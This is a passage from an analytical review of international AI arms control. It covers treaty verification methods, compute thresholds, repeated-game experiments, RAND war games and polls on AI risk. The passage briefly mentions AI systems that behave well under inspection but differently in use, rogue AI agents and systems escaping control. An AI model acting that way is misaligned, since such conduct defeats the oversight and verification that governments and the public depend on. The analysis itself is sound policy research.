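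The pace of change in AI is a serious problem for a treaty modeled on START. Washington and Moscow agreed on the basic rules for counting warheads in December 1987, and the treaty came into force seven years later. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, which would multiply it about 16,000 times over seven years. Negotiators could not expect a limit set at the start of talks to make sense at the end.

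The private development of AI is less of a break with the past, because companies also made CFCs, which governments regulated successfully. But CFC producers could sell substitutes, while an AI company that stopped training its best systems might have nothing comparable to sell. AI companies also have commercial secrets to protect, as drug and biotechnology firms did when the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons.

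AI is more like the aircraft of the 1930s than the battleships because it has wide civilian use. Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers could have made limits on tanks and other mechanised forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost would have been enormous. Banning every large AI training run would remove the need to distinguish military projects from civilian ones, but at a similar kind of cost. The claim that AI leaves few physical traces is more open to dispute, because Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need facilities that a rival could recognise.

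Fujimoto and Benz also raise a problem that earlier treaties didn't have. Treaty inspectors measured physical objects, and experts from both sides could agree on what a radiation detector showed. No comparable test can show that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability or will follow orders in a crisis. A system might behave well under inspection and differently in use, so a government could promise restraint in good faith without being able to guarantee what its own military AI would do.

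Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting the compute used for military AI, which inspectors could measure, and leaving civilian AI alone. The proposal depends on their untested hypothesis that compute predicts danger better in military systems than in others. It would also require inspectors to keep civilian chips from being used for military work, a problem similar to the one that defeated limits on aircraft. They admit that AI may be harder to verify than biology, and that an agreement without credible checks might provide little security.

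One near-term proposal is for governments to share information about their military AI, since binding limits may be premature. Its proponents also argue that each country has a selfish reason to want its rivals to keep people in control of their weapons, because an enemy's autonomous system might be more dangerous than an enemy's officers. The United States and China stated in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither can check that the other is complying.

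## Whether AI rules can be verified without exposing secrets

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 weapon technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, to see how each affected states' efforts to limit it. Nearly all have civilian counterparts, so a treaty has to separate what it bans from what it allows. Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology on two scales.

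The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the two look like, how states develop and deploy them, and how quickly a state could turn the civilian version into a weapon. A battleship has large guns and heavy armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a laboratory that develops vaccines may look much like one that develops biological weapons. The harder it is to tell military uses from civilian ones, the more monitoring a treaty needs.

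The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more integrated a technology is, the more secrets an inspection exposes. Nuclear plants are separate from most other activities, so their inspectors learn little about a country's army. An inspector in a drone factory might learn about many other drones the country makes.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
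|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Protecting secrets is the main problem (16 cases, including warships) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Detecting violations is the main problem (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | The "dead zone", with both problems (5 cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones) |

The table has 29 cases because some technologies changed category over time. In the dead zone, only biological weapons were covered by a treaty, and that treaty had no inspections.

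Long-range missiles became easier to control. In 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this difference made the 1972 agreement possible, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. The two explanations are compatible, since American analysts needed both a visible difference and a way to see it.

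Anti-satellite weapons became harder to control. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington considered civilian, and three rounds of talks failed. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might make it possible to distinguish weapons from other spacecraft but would expose too much about American military and civilian spacecraft.

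### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone. In an essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they explain that military and civilian AI may run on the same software, and that checking what a system is for could require access to its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for using it. That access could also reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear plants are not being used to help make bombs.

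The historical evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies, such as microprocessors, that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as a technology of that kind. Only five cases fall in the dead zone. AI also covers several activities, some of which would be easier for an inspector to check than others.

| Activity | Can an outsider tell whether it breaks a rule? | What else would inspection reveal? |
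|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Partly, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power | Little from a chip count, but a great deal from the code and data |
| Deployed model | Hardly, because one model can plan both parcel deliveries and military supplies | How companies, armies and spy agencies use AI |
| Autonomous weapon | Often not, because the weapon is visible but its software isn't | How the weapon finds targets and how it might fail |

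A limit on all large training runs, military or civilian, removes the need to tell the two apart. It does less to protect secrets, because inspectors still have to work in data centres that may also serve an army or a spy agency.

Autonomous weapons are the hardest of the three to verify. A cruise missile is recognisable as a weapon, but its appearance doesn't show whether a person or a program chooses the target. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe add that AI may also make weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, for example, so it could look much more like a cargo ship. Armies and companies both use drones already, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to speed up the conversion of civilian ones to military use.

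Agreements could limit what states do with AI instead of what they build. Other countries can often see the effects of an attack even if they can't inspect the software behind it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That delay may be tolerable for rules on drone strikes, but not for a system that escapes control or gives its owner a decisive advantage.

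### Making military AI easier to recognise

Governments could also deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. In their essay for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would set common standards for AI in weapons. Members might mark military systems cryptographically, run them on separate hardware and networks, or require that people be able to follow the systems' reasoning. They would audit each other and supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards.

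Government decisions can make a technology easier to recognise. For example, the superpowers put their missiles in silos to help them survive an attack, which also made the missiles easier to tell apart from space rockets.

Vaynman and Volpe think companies would have selfish reasons to join:

- **Higher prices:** Certified wood sells for more than ordinary wood, and governments might likewise pay more for AI that meets the standards.
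- **Access to markets:** American chemical companies faced losses of up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of trade under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- **Help from governments:** States can provide border controls and other enforcement that companies can't provide for themselves.

The proposal doesn't solve the problem of secret military work. A mark can prove that a system is military, but an unmarked system may be military too. Auditors would have to look inside unmarked systems to find out, which brings back the original difficulty of inspecting systems without exposing secrets.

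Vaynman and Volpe also argue that the cartel would work only if no state could keep a secret advantage for long, cheating brought only a small advantage, and the rules did not expose companies' important secrets. The first two conditions exclude the case that worries governments most, in which a hidden project wins the race.

### What engineers might make verifiable

In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about data centres. Their report, led from Oxford, says that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. To avoid making the task look too easy, it assumes that:

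1. Developers can spread the training of a large model across many sites with little loss of efficiency.
2. Algorithms improve quickly, so the same amount of compute produces much more capable systems.
3. Armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work.
4. Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The next table gives their estimates for different kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
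|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate some risk of misuse | Yes, with the same limitation |
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI in weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

Harack and colleagues agree with Vaynman and Volpe about weapons but not about data centres. Vaynman and Volpe expect inspectors to need access to algorithms and data, but Harack and colleagues think computers could check both without showing them to any inspector.

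The estimate for data centres is a judgement about what engineers could build, since no two rival states have tried such a system. It also depends on governments starting serious work. If they don't, most AI computing will remain unverifiable, according to the report.

### A treaty with a limit on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a detailed example of what inspectors might have to check. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty would start with the United States and China, with the goal of including every other country.

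The draft treaty measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. It would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was nearly as capable as the best models in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have banned its training.

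Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could still run existing models and develop AI for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have drawbacks for both sides. They say the United States would give up its lead, some useful AI would be lost, and inspections could leak secrets. They also say neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in 2025 to accept it.

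### How inspectors would check the limit

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the available verification methods. It assumes that the cheater is a well-funded government, which is a much harder opponent than a company avoiding regulation. The next table combines its assessments with those of the Oxford report.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | How ready it is |
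|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and counts | Chips missing from declared sites | How much computing power a country has, and where | Inspectors could start now |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared equipment or forbidden connections | The site's layout, weak points and other work | Possible now if governments allow access |
| Records of computation | Chip time that the owner can't explain | The timing and size of projects | Owners can keep records now, but proving them accurate needs more research |
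| Privacy-preserving checks | Forbidden code, data or training runs | Ideally, only whether the owner complied | Some chips have useful features, but a full system would take years |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Potentially anything a spy or employee knows | Available now, but unreliable alone |

#### Finding and counting the chips

Each government would first declare where its AI chips are. Inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure the chips stayed there. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is practical because few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

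Tracking only new chips would miss those that already exist. If 100,000 old chips remain hidden while the world's total grows from one million to ten million, the hidden share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, but those chips can still do as much work as before. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing chips too, using sales records, power consumption and intelligence.

Chips might eventually report their own locations. A server at a known place would send a message to the chip and time the reply. If the reply took a hundredth of a second, the chip would have to be within about 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. This check would reveal only a rough location and wouldn't require a visit. But the server has to verify that the right chip replied, which depends on a secret key inside the chip. Current chips may not protect such a key well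 enough against a government.

#### Inspecting the data centre

Inspectors then have to find out what the chips can do together. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model that answers users' questions sends out relatively little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference to prevent training while still allowing models to serve users. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group but only slow ones to the outside. It could still serve users, but it couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run.

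Such limits would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But they would have to visit regularly to check the connections, and could learn about anything else in the building. A state could reduce that risk by keeping its AI chips away from secret military equipment.

#### Accounting for the chips' time

A data centre could also keep a record of everything its chips did. Inspectors would try to confirm enough of the record to show that the unconfirmed chip time was too short for a forbidden run.

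If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 percent of them to rule out such a run. Limits on connections between chips make this easier, because inspectors can ignore time on chips that can't join a large training run.

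Inspectors could confirm a record by repeating part of the declared work on other computers and comparing the results. That would require a data centre that both sides trusted with the original code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They doubt that inspectors could instead identify the work from outside measurements such as power use, because a determined government would try to mislead them.

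#### Checking the work without seeing it

Harack and colleagues propose a way to let computers inspect the secrets. It has four steps:

1. While the owner's chips work, the system produces short codes, called cryptographic commitments, from the program and data they use. The codes reveal nothing about the originals, but an altered version wouldn't match them.
2. The owner later sends the originals in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
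3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the codes, then test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the results leave the building.

Confidential computing, which some AI chips already support, could provide the commitments. It lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the data. But existing chips may not be secure enough against governments, and new features would take several years to reach a large share of the world's chips. Nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it, so China might distrust features that Nvidia had added, and the United States might distrust features from Huawei.

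Alternatively, separate devices could produce commitments from all the data passing through a data centre's network. These devices could use simpler chips, which the two states could make together or test more easily. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy such equipment after only several months of focused work. They say nobody yet knows how long it would take to use the scheme on a large scale or what it would cost.

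Scher and Thiergart are similarly optimistic about one version of the security processor that Aarne and Petrie discuss. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Aarne co-wrote the Oxford report, and Scher worked on both that report and the draft treaty, so these sources are not fully independent.

If a developer knows the tests in advance, it can prepare its system to pass them, but if the tests are secret, it can't be sure what information they will extract. Harack and colleagues suggest further checks to show that each secret test does only what its owner claims.

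#### Looking for what nobody declared

All these methods work best at sites that a government has declared. Satellites and other intelligence can reveal large buildings and unusual power use at undeclared sites, but they can't reliably show what the chips inside are computing. Employees might know, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of rule. Harack and colleagues caution against relying on people alone.

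Several imperfect verification methods can work well together. If two independent methods each have a 60 percent chance of finding a breach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 percent. The gain is smaller if the same deception can defeat both. In Gan's example, a detection chance of about a third was enough to deter a breach.

### Why compute thresholds wear out

A fixed limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²². Under the draft treaty, a developer could then train it without asking permission.

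The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken as quickly. To keep the same control over capability, it would have to fall from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues would consider wrong in any case.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar jump while a treaty is in force might leave governments little time to change the treaty's limits.

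Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better general-purpose AI and research that could undermine verification. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so intelligence agencies and interviewers might be able to check what those people work on. But research is easier to hide than a data centre, and watching scientists threatens their freedom. Scientists also know their employers' secrets, so interviewing them could expose more than counting chips would.

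If developers can train one model across many sites (distributed training), a treaty can't cover only the largest data centres, and inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip time at all the sites. In the earlier example, inspectors had to account for more than 90 percent of the chip time at one data centre. If ten such centres could work together, they would have to account for more than 99 percent. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small sites.

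A model may also become more capable without a new training run. Reasoning models can solve harder problems when they use more compute to answer, and a limit on training doesn't count that compute. Limiting it too would affect every company that runs a model, and checking compliance would expose much more of the economy to inspection.

### When solving one problem worsens another

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026) that these problems make each other worse. He considers an agreement less ambitious than the draft treaty. The United States and China could continue training but would have to declare every large run in advance. A run above an agreed amount of compute would be illegal only if its owner failed to declare it or blocked monitoring.

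Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that are hard to alter. A joint technical body would compare selected records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access if they didn't match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond.

Each state would be warned of what the other was training, which could spare both from costly emergency programmes in response to a surprise. Daley admits that the leading state would have little reason to join if it expected its temporary lead to become permanent, because the warning would help its rival catch up.

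Even this limited agreement could expose secrets. To check a declaration, the technical body might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and when they are in use. A rival could use the answers to estimate how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Better technology also makes monitoring more revealing. A single report that a data centre complied may reveal almost nothing, but a rival could combine a year of such reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out a laboratory's schedule. The rival could also store the reports and reanalyse them later with better AI.

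Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to provide less information, leaving its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of verification, which requires more access.

A dispute over nuclear testing shows how politics can decide how much verification is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but no scientific evidence showed that three inspections were too few and seven were enough. Later that year, the two countries signed a treaty that left out underground tests.

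### Whether the loop prevents agreement

Daley gives good reasons to expect a loop but doesn't estimate how strong it is. Suppose each new inspection measure removes all the doubt between two governments, but fear of spying then leads to restrictions that bring doubt back. If half of it returns each time, 10 units of doubt fall to 5 and then to 2.5, and the governments move towards agreement. If 120 percent returns, the doubt grows to 12 and then to 14.4, and further talks make matters worse. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI.

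The methods in the Oxford report would weaken the loop by giving more assurance for each secret exposed. Harack and colleagues assume that armies will use AI for secret work, so they have considered Daley's concern about military data centres. They also caution that no real system will achieve perfect privacy.

Daley's best point against them is that even the information the system is meant to release can reveal secrets. The neutral data centre can keep a model's code secret, but it still has to report to the other government whether the owner complied. Frequent reports reveal more about the owner's schedule, while infrequent ones give a cheat more time. In Gan's example, the response window had shrunk to 5.7 months after two years, so with quarterly reports, more than half of it could pass before anyone saw a breach.

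This suggests that the Oxford report's optimism is most justified for simple rules. A check that a run stayed below a compute limit can give a yes or no answer, and inspectors need to know little about the model. Rules about what a model may do would require more tests and more judgement, so each side would have more to hide and dispute. The draft treaty's ban on research would be even harder to verify, because privacy-preserving computers can't monitor scientists' thoughts.

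Daley wants monitoring systems to have what he calls filterability, which means the inspected state can confirm what information a system collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore what they weren't supposed to see. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole system could do this against a hostile government.

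He also proposes that experts from both sides test the methods before negotiators take fixed positions. The experts would agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, repeat each other's experiments and publish what remained uncertain. Treaty opponents would then find it harder to present every imaginable form of cheating as proof that verification was impossible.

An international group of seismologists did similar work for the nuclear test ban. They began long before governments agreed on the treaty, and their methods later became part of its verification system. But the work took two decades, and the physics of underground explosions did not change in that time. If AI algorithms improve threefold each year, a fixed compute limit will be about 240 times weaker after five years.

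## Experiments, war games and surveys

The models show what rational governments would do given certain payoffs. But people may not choose as the models predict, and governments may not value the outcomes as the modellers assume. Economists have studied how people choose by paying them to play the prisoner's dilemma. Opinion surveys and war games, in which officials and experts act out a crisis, give some evidence of how people value the outcomes.

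### Paying people to cooperate or cheat

A laboratory game cannot go on forever, so economists end it at random. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that the players know. For a player who cares only about money, that probability works like *δ*, the weight on the next period's payoff in the repeated-game condition.

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, people played in pairs, and after every round each learned exactly what the other had done. When a game ended, each player started a new one with someone else. The next table gives the review's estimates of how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game, with the same payoffs throughout.

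| Chance of another round | In their first game | In their seventh game | In their fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to how long the game is likely to last, while experienced players respond strongly. Economists missed this at first because the earliest experiments had each person play only one game under each set of conditions. The United States and China will probably have only one AI race, so they may behave more like the beginners than the experienced players. Unlike the participants, they have advisers who can work out the consequences before the first move, and they can learn from decades of arms control.

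Meeting the repeated-game condition makes cooperation more likely but doesn't ensure it. By the seventh game, 49 percent of players cooperated in the first round when the condition held, compared with 14 percent when it didn't. If each player cooperates about half the time, independently of the other, both cooperate in only about a quarter of pairs.

The participants took into account what a player loses by cooperating with a cheat, which the condition leaves out. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also consider a stricter test, called risk dominance. Cooperation passes this test if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cheat throughout or to cooperate until someone cheats.

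Let *g* be the gain from cheating on a partner who cooperates, and *ℓ* the loss from cooperating with a partner who cheats. Both are fractions of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual cheating. Cooperation is risk dominant if

*δ* ≥ (*g* + *ℓ*)/(1 + *g* + *ℓ*).

With the payoffs in Gan's model of a pause, *g* is 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47, and *ℓ* is 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. The lowest *δ* rises from 0.32 under the original condition to 0.42 under the stricter one. If a state that waited while its rival advanced received −5 instead of 0.6, the original condition would still require only 0.32, but the stricter one would require 0.82. A government that fears ruin if its rival betrays it may therefore refuse to start cooperating, even when the threat of a renewed race would be enough to deter both sides from cheating.

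By the seventh game, 56 percent of players cooperated where cooperation passed the stricter test, compared with 16 percent where it failed. Cooperation was still rare in some experiments that passed. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates only where cooperating was the better choice even for players who seriously doubted their partners.

This is also a reason for caution about trust dilemmas. A prisoner's dilemma that is likely to continue for long enough resembles a trust dilemma, because each player does best to cooperate if the other will. Trust dilemmas are a type of coordination game, and Dal Bó and Fréchette cite earlier experiments in which players of coordination games did not always settle on the equilibrium that was best for everyone.

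The risk-dominance test gives different results for two of the trust dilemmas described earlier. Restraint passes easily with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, where a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. It fails in the RAND example where haste reduces each country's payoff by 3, because a state needs to be at least two thirds sure that its rival will hold back. If governments behave like the participants, the two countries in the RAND example may well race, although both would be better off if neither did.

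Cooperation also tends to collapse near the end when players know which round will be the last. This fits Sytsma and Moon's warning that an agreement weakens as AGI approaches. But in the laboratory games, unlike in the AI race, cheating didn't bring the end closer or make a player stronger in the next round.

### When players can't be sure who cheated

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) tested what happens when players receive unreliable information about each other. They recruited 206 people at New York University for games with a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. On average, a player earned 42.2 points if both cooperated, 19.8 if both cheated, 50.2 for cheating alone and 11.8 for cooperating alone.

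One group saw what their partners had actually done. The other two saw only a signal of their partner's action, which was wrong 10 percent of the time. In one of these two groups, both players saw both signals, so each knew what the other had been told. In the other, each player saw only the signal about their partner. The table shows how often people cooperated in their last four games.

| What a player saw | First round | All rounds |
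|---|---|---|
| The partner's real choice | 65% | 46% |
| Both unreliable signals | 73% | 58% |
| Only the signal about the partner | 61% | 46% |

Over all rounds, people who shared the unreliable signals cooperated significantly more than those who saw everything accurately. A 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber also found that a little error increased cooperation, but an earlier one by Aoyagi and Fréchette found that it reduced cooperation.

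Players coped with the errors by becoming slower to punish. When both players cooperated, each round had a 19 percent chance of producing at least one signal that wrongly indicated cheating. If both players saw the signals and stopped cooperating for good after the first bad one, they would have achieved only about 37 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. Among people who received unreliable signals, the most common cooperative strategies instead allowed at least one bad signal before punishment. In the 2019 published version of the paper, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that such changes in strategy limited the damage from the errors.

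Waiting for a second bad report before responding may be too dangerous in an AI agreement. If each report independently has a 10 percent chance of being a false alarm, the chance that two in a row are both false is 1 percent. But waiting also gives a rival that is cheating at least two periods before anyone responds, which makes it harder to deter, or impossible to deter if two periods are enough to win.

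The conditions in the experiment were also unusually good for cooperation. If players had known each other's real choices, the payoffs would have made cooperation worthwhile even for someone who saw only about a 4 percent chance that their partner would cooperate. The signal revealed 90 percent of cheating in the same round, whereas the minimum monitoring needed to deter a breakout in Gan's example detects about a third of breaches within a year. The experiment therefore shows that people can tolerate false alarms when they have a lot to gain and little to fear from a single betrayal, but not that governments could do so when one betrayal might be decisive.

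Business cartels offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. As Aoyagi and colleagues report, Harrington and Skrzypacz found that companies fixing the prices of citric acid, lysine and vitamins put great effort into showing each other their sales. They also sold to one another to shift profits between members, much like the side payments a state leading in AI might offer one that is behind. The cartels couldn't ask a court to enforce their bargains, so they needed a way to detect cheating and had to make restraint profitable for every member.

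Cooperation is harder in larger groups. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs, people in groups of 6 or 14 met a different member each round and saw only the results of their own meetings. They failed to sustain cooperation even where it was theoretically possible. An AI agreement with many members would face a similar problem if each government knew only about its own dealings, so a common inspectorate that reported to all of them would help.

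Cooperation was probably harder in most of these experiments than in real diplomacy, because the players were anonymous strangers who could not negotiate a treaty. But the low stakes made it easier, since the worst outcome was a smaller payment. The results are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often two governments would cooperate.

### Officials and experts in a simulated crisis

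War games use players who know more about government, but researchers have much less control over the experiment. RAND has run the largest programme of war games on AGI, modelled on "Day After" games, in which players decide how to respond to a crisis. Girven counted 52 sessions in the programme's first year, based on nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each lasted two hours, which works out at about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total since then in the hundreds.

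*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the United States had, which in turn depended on what they understood by AGI. Players who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

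This supports the models' focus on the value of coming first, because people who disagreed about that value also disagreed about what to do. It also suggests that officials who believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may act before anyone has checked the evidence or approached the rival, a danger the models omit.

Two other RAND scenarios begin with a danger to everyone. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, the players act as the president's senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran this exercise four times. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic. The 119 participants in its ten sessions included senior government officials.

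Players in these exercises recommend an American response. The exercises can show whether American officials would consider asking Beijing for help, but not whether Beijing would agree, because Americans' guesses about China's reaction are weak evidence of what its leaders would do.

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players on separate teams run the United States, China and leading AI companies, while a moderator decides what their choices lead to. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are, had become more likely.

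The American team chose the export ban, so the game shows that well-informed people may try to hold a rival back before they try to bargain with it. But it was the moderator who decided that the ban raised the risk of war, and another moderator might have decided that it made China readier to negotiate. How often players reach an agreement would depend on such rulings, and on whether the rules gave them any way to verify one.

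A game's starting assumptions can also decide its result. One player described two games based on scenarios of AI development. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expected in reality. It led an international agreement to pause, and humanity won easily. In the second, China's government had these traits instead, and the AI systems won easily. The player observed that China had much less leverage than the United States. This is only one person's account of two games, but it fits the view that an agreement needs the support of the state with the most chips.

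War-game players may understand how a government makes decisions better than laboratory participants do. But they have two hours, they won't have to live with the outcome, and they learn from the scenario at the start that AGI is important, which real leaders may need much longer to accept.

### Whether fear of losing control is growing

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium serves each state's interest if its leaders think losing control of superintelligence would be harmful enough. They see signs, partly from opinion polls, that this perceived harm is growing.

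| Poll of Americans | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | They were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction | 43% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI poses risks to humanity | 61% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% |

These polls can't establish a trend, because each used a different question. The rise from 43 to 64 percent might reflect only the wording, since it is easier to agree that a technology should be safe than to say that it might kill everyone. Roussel and colleagues also describe the Reuters/Ipsos poll as confirming the 2025 result, but it came more than two years earlier and concerned risk in general. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with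 it. Its poll could still be accurate, but independent pollsters would need to repeat one question over several years to show whether opinion was changing.

Other evidence for a rise includes open letters by researchers and company heads, and government actions in 2023 and 2024. One was President Biden's order requiring AI developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so US policy has not moved consistently in one direction. Governments also set up AI safety institutes, but a government can pay for safety research and still want to win the AI race.

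For the same reason, public worry is a poor measure of how bad losing control would be compared with winning, which is the quantity the model uses. A voter may be very afraid of superintelligence and still want America to build it first.

A better survey could ask people the highest risk of doom they would accept for their country to build superintelligence if no rival were building it. In the LessWrong post's model, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at that level of risk. Anyone who thought the real risk was higher than the risk they would accept should favour a pause that both countries keep.

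We would also learn more from polls with separate questions about stopping alone and stopping together. A respondent who would stop only if China did has the preferences of a trust dilemma, while one who would build even if China stopped would need the threat of punishment to comply. The 64 percent who agreed that superintelligence should wait until it is safe could include both kinds of respondent.

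Opponents of a moratorium often attack the idea of one country stopping alone. Roussel and colleagues cite a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed out that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. Someone could accept this argument and still support a verified pause by both the United States and China.

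Surveys of AI researchers give numbers closer to those in the models. In one survey with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Median estimates of the chance of extinction itself are typically around 5 percent. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. Roussel and colleagues set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, but none of these surveys measured exactly that risk.

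With the values used earlier for two equal states, including a 15 percent risk from racing, a mutual pause is stable if the harm from losing control is above 1.59. If the risk is 5 percent, that threshold rises to 2.93, so governments have to fear a disaster considerably more before a pause serves their interest. Researchers may understand the technology better than ministers do, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk a government would take to defeat a rival.

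Trends in American opinion are weak evidence about China, whose government would also have to want the agreement. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a university in Beijing, includes one contributor's first-hand account of unofficial talks between Chinese and American scientists and policy experts. In these talks, known as Track II dialogues, the two sides have continued to discuss loss of control and AI-assisted cyber and biological threats despite growing tension between their governments. In the contributor's experience, many experts on both sides have similar concerns.

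That suggests some influential people in China would understand the case for an agreement. But people who join talks about AI risk are likely to be more worried about it than officials who stay away. They may also find it easier to agree on the dangers than on what their own country should give up to reduce them.

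## What the United States, China and other states have done

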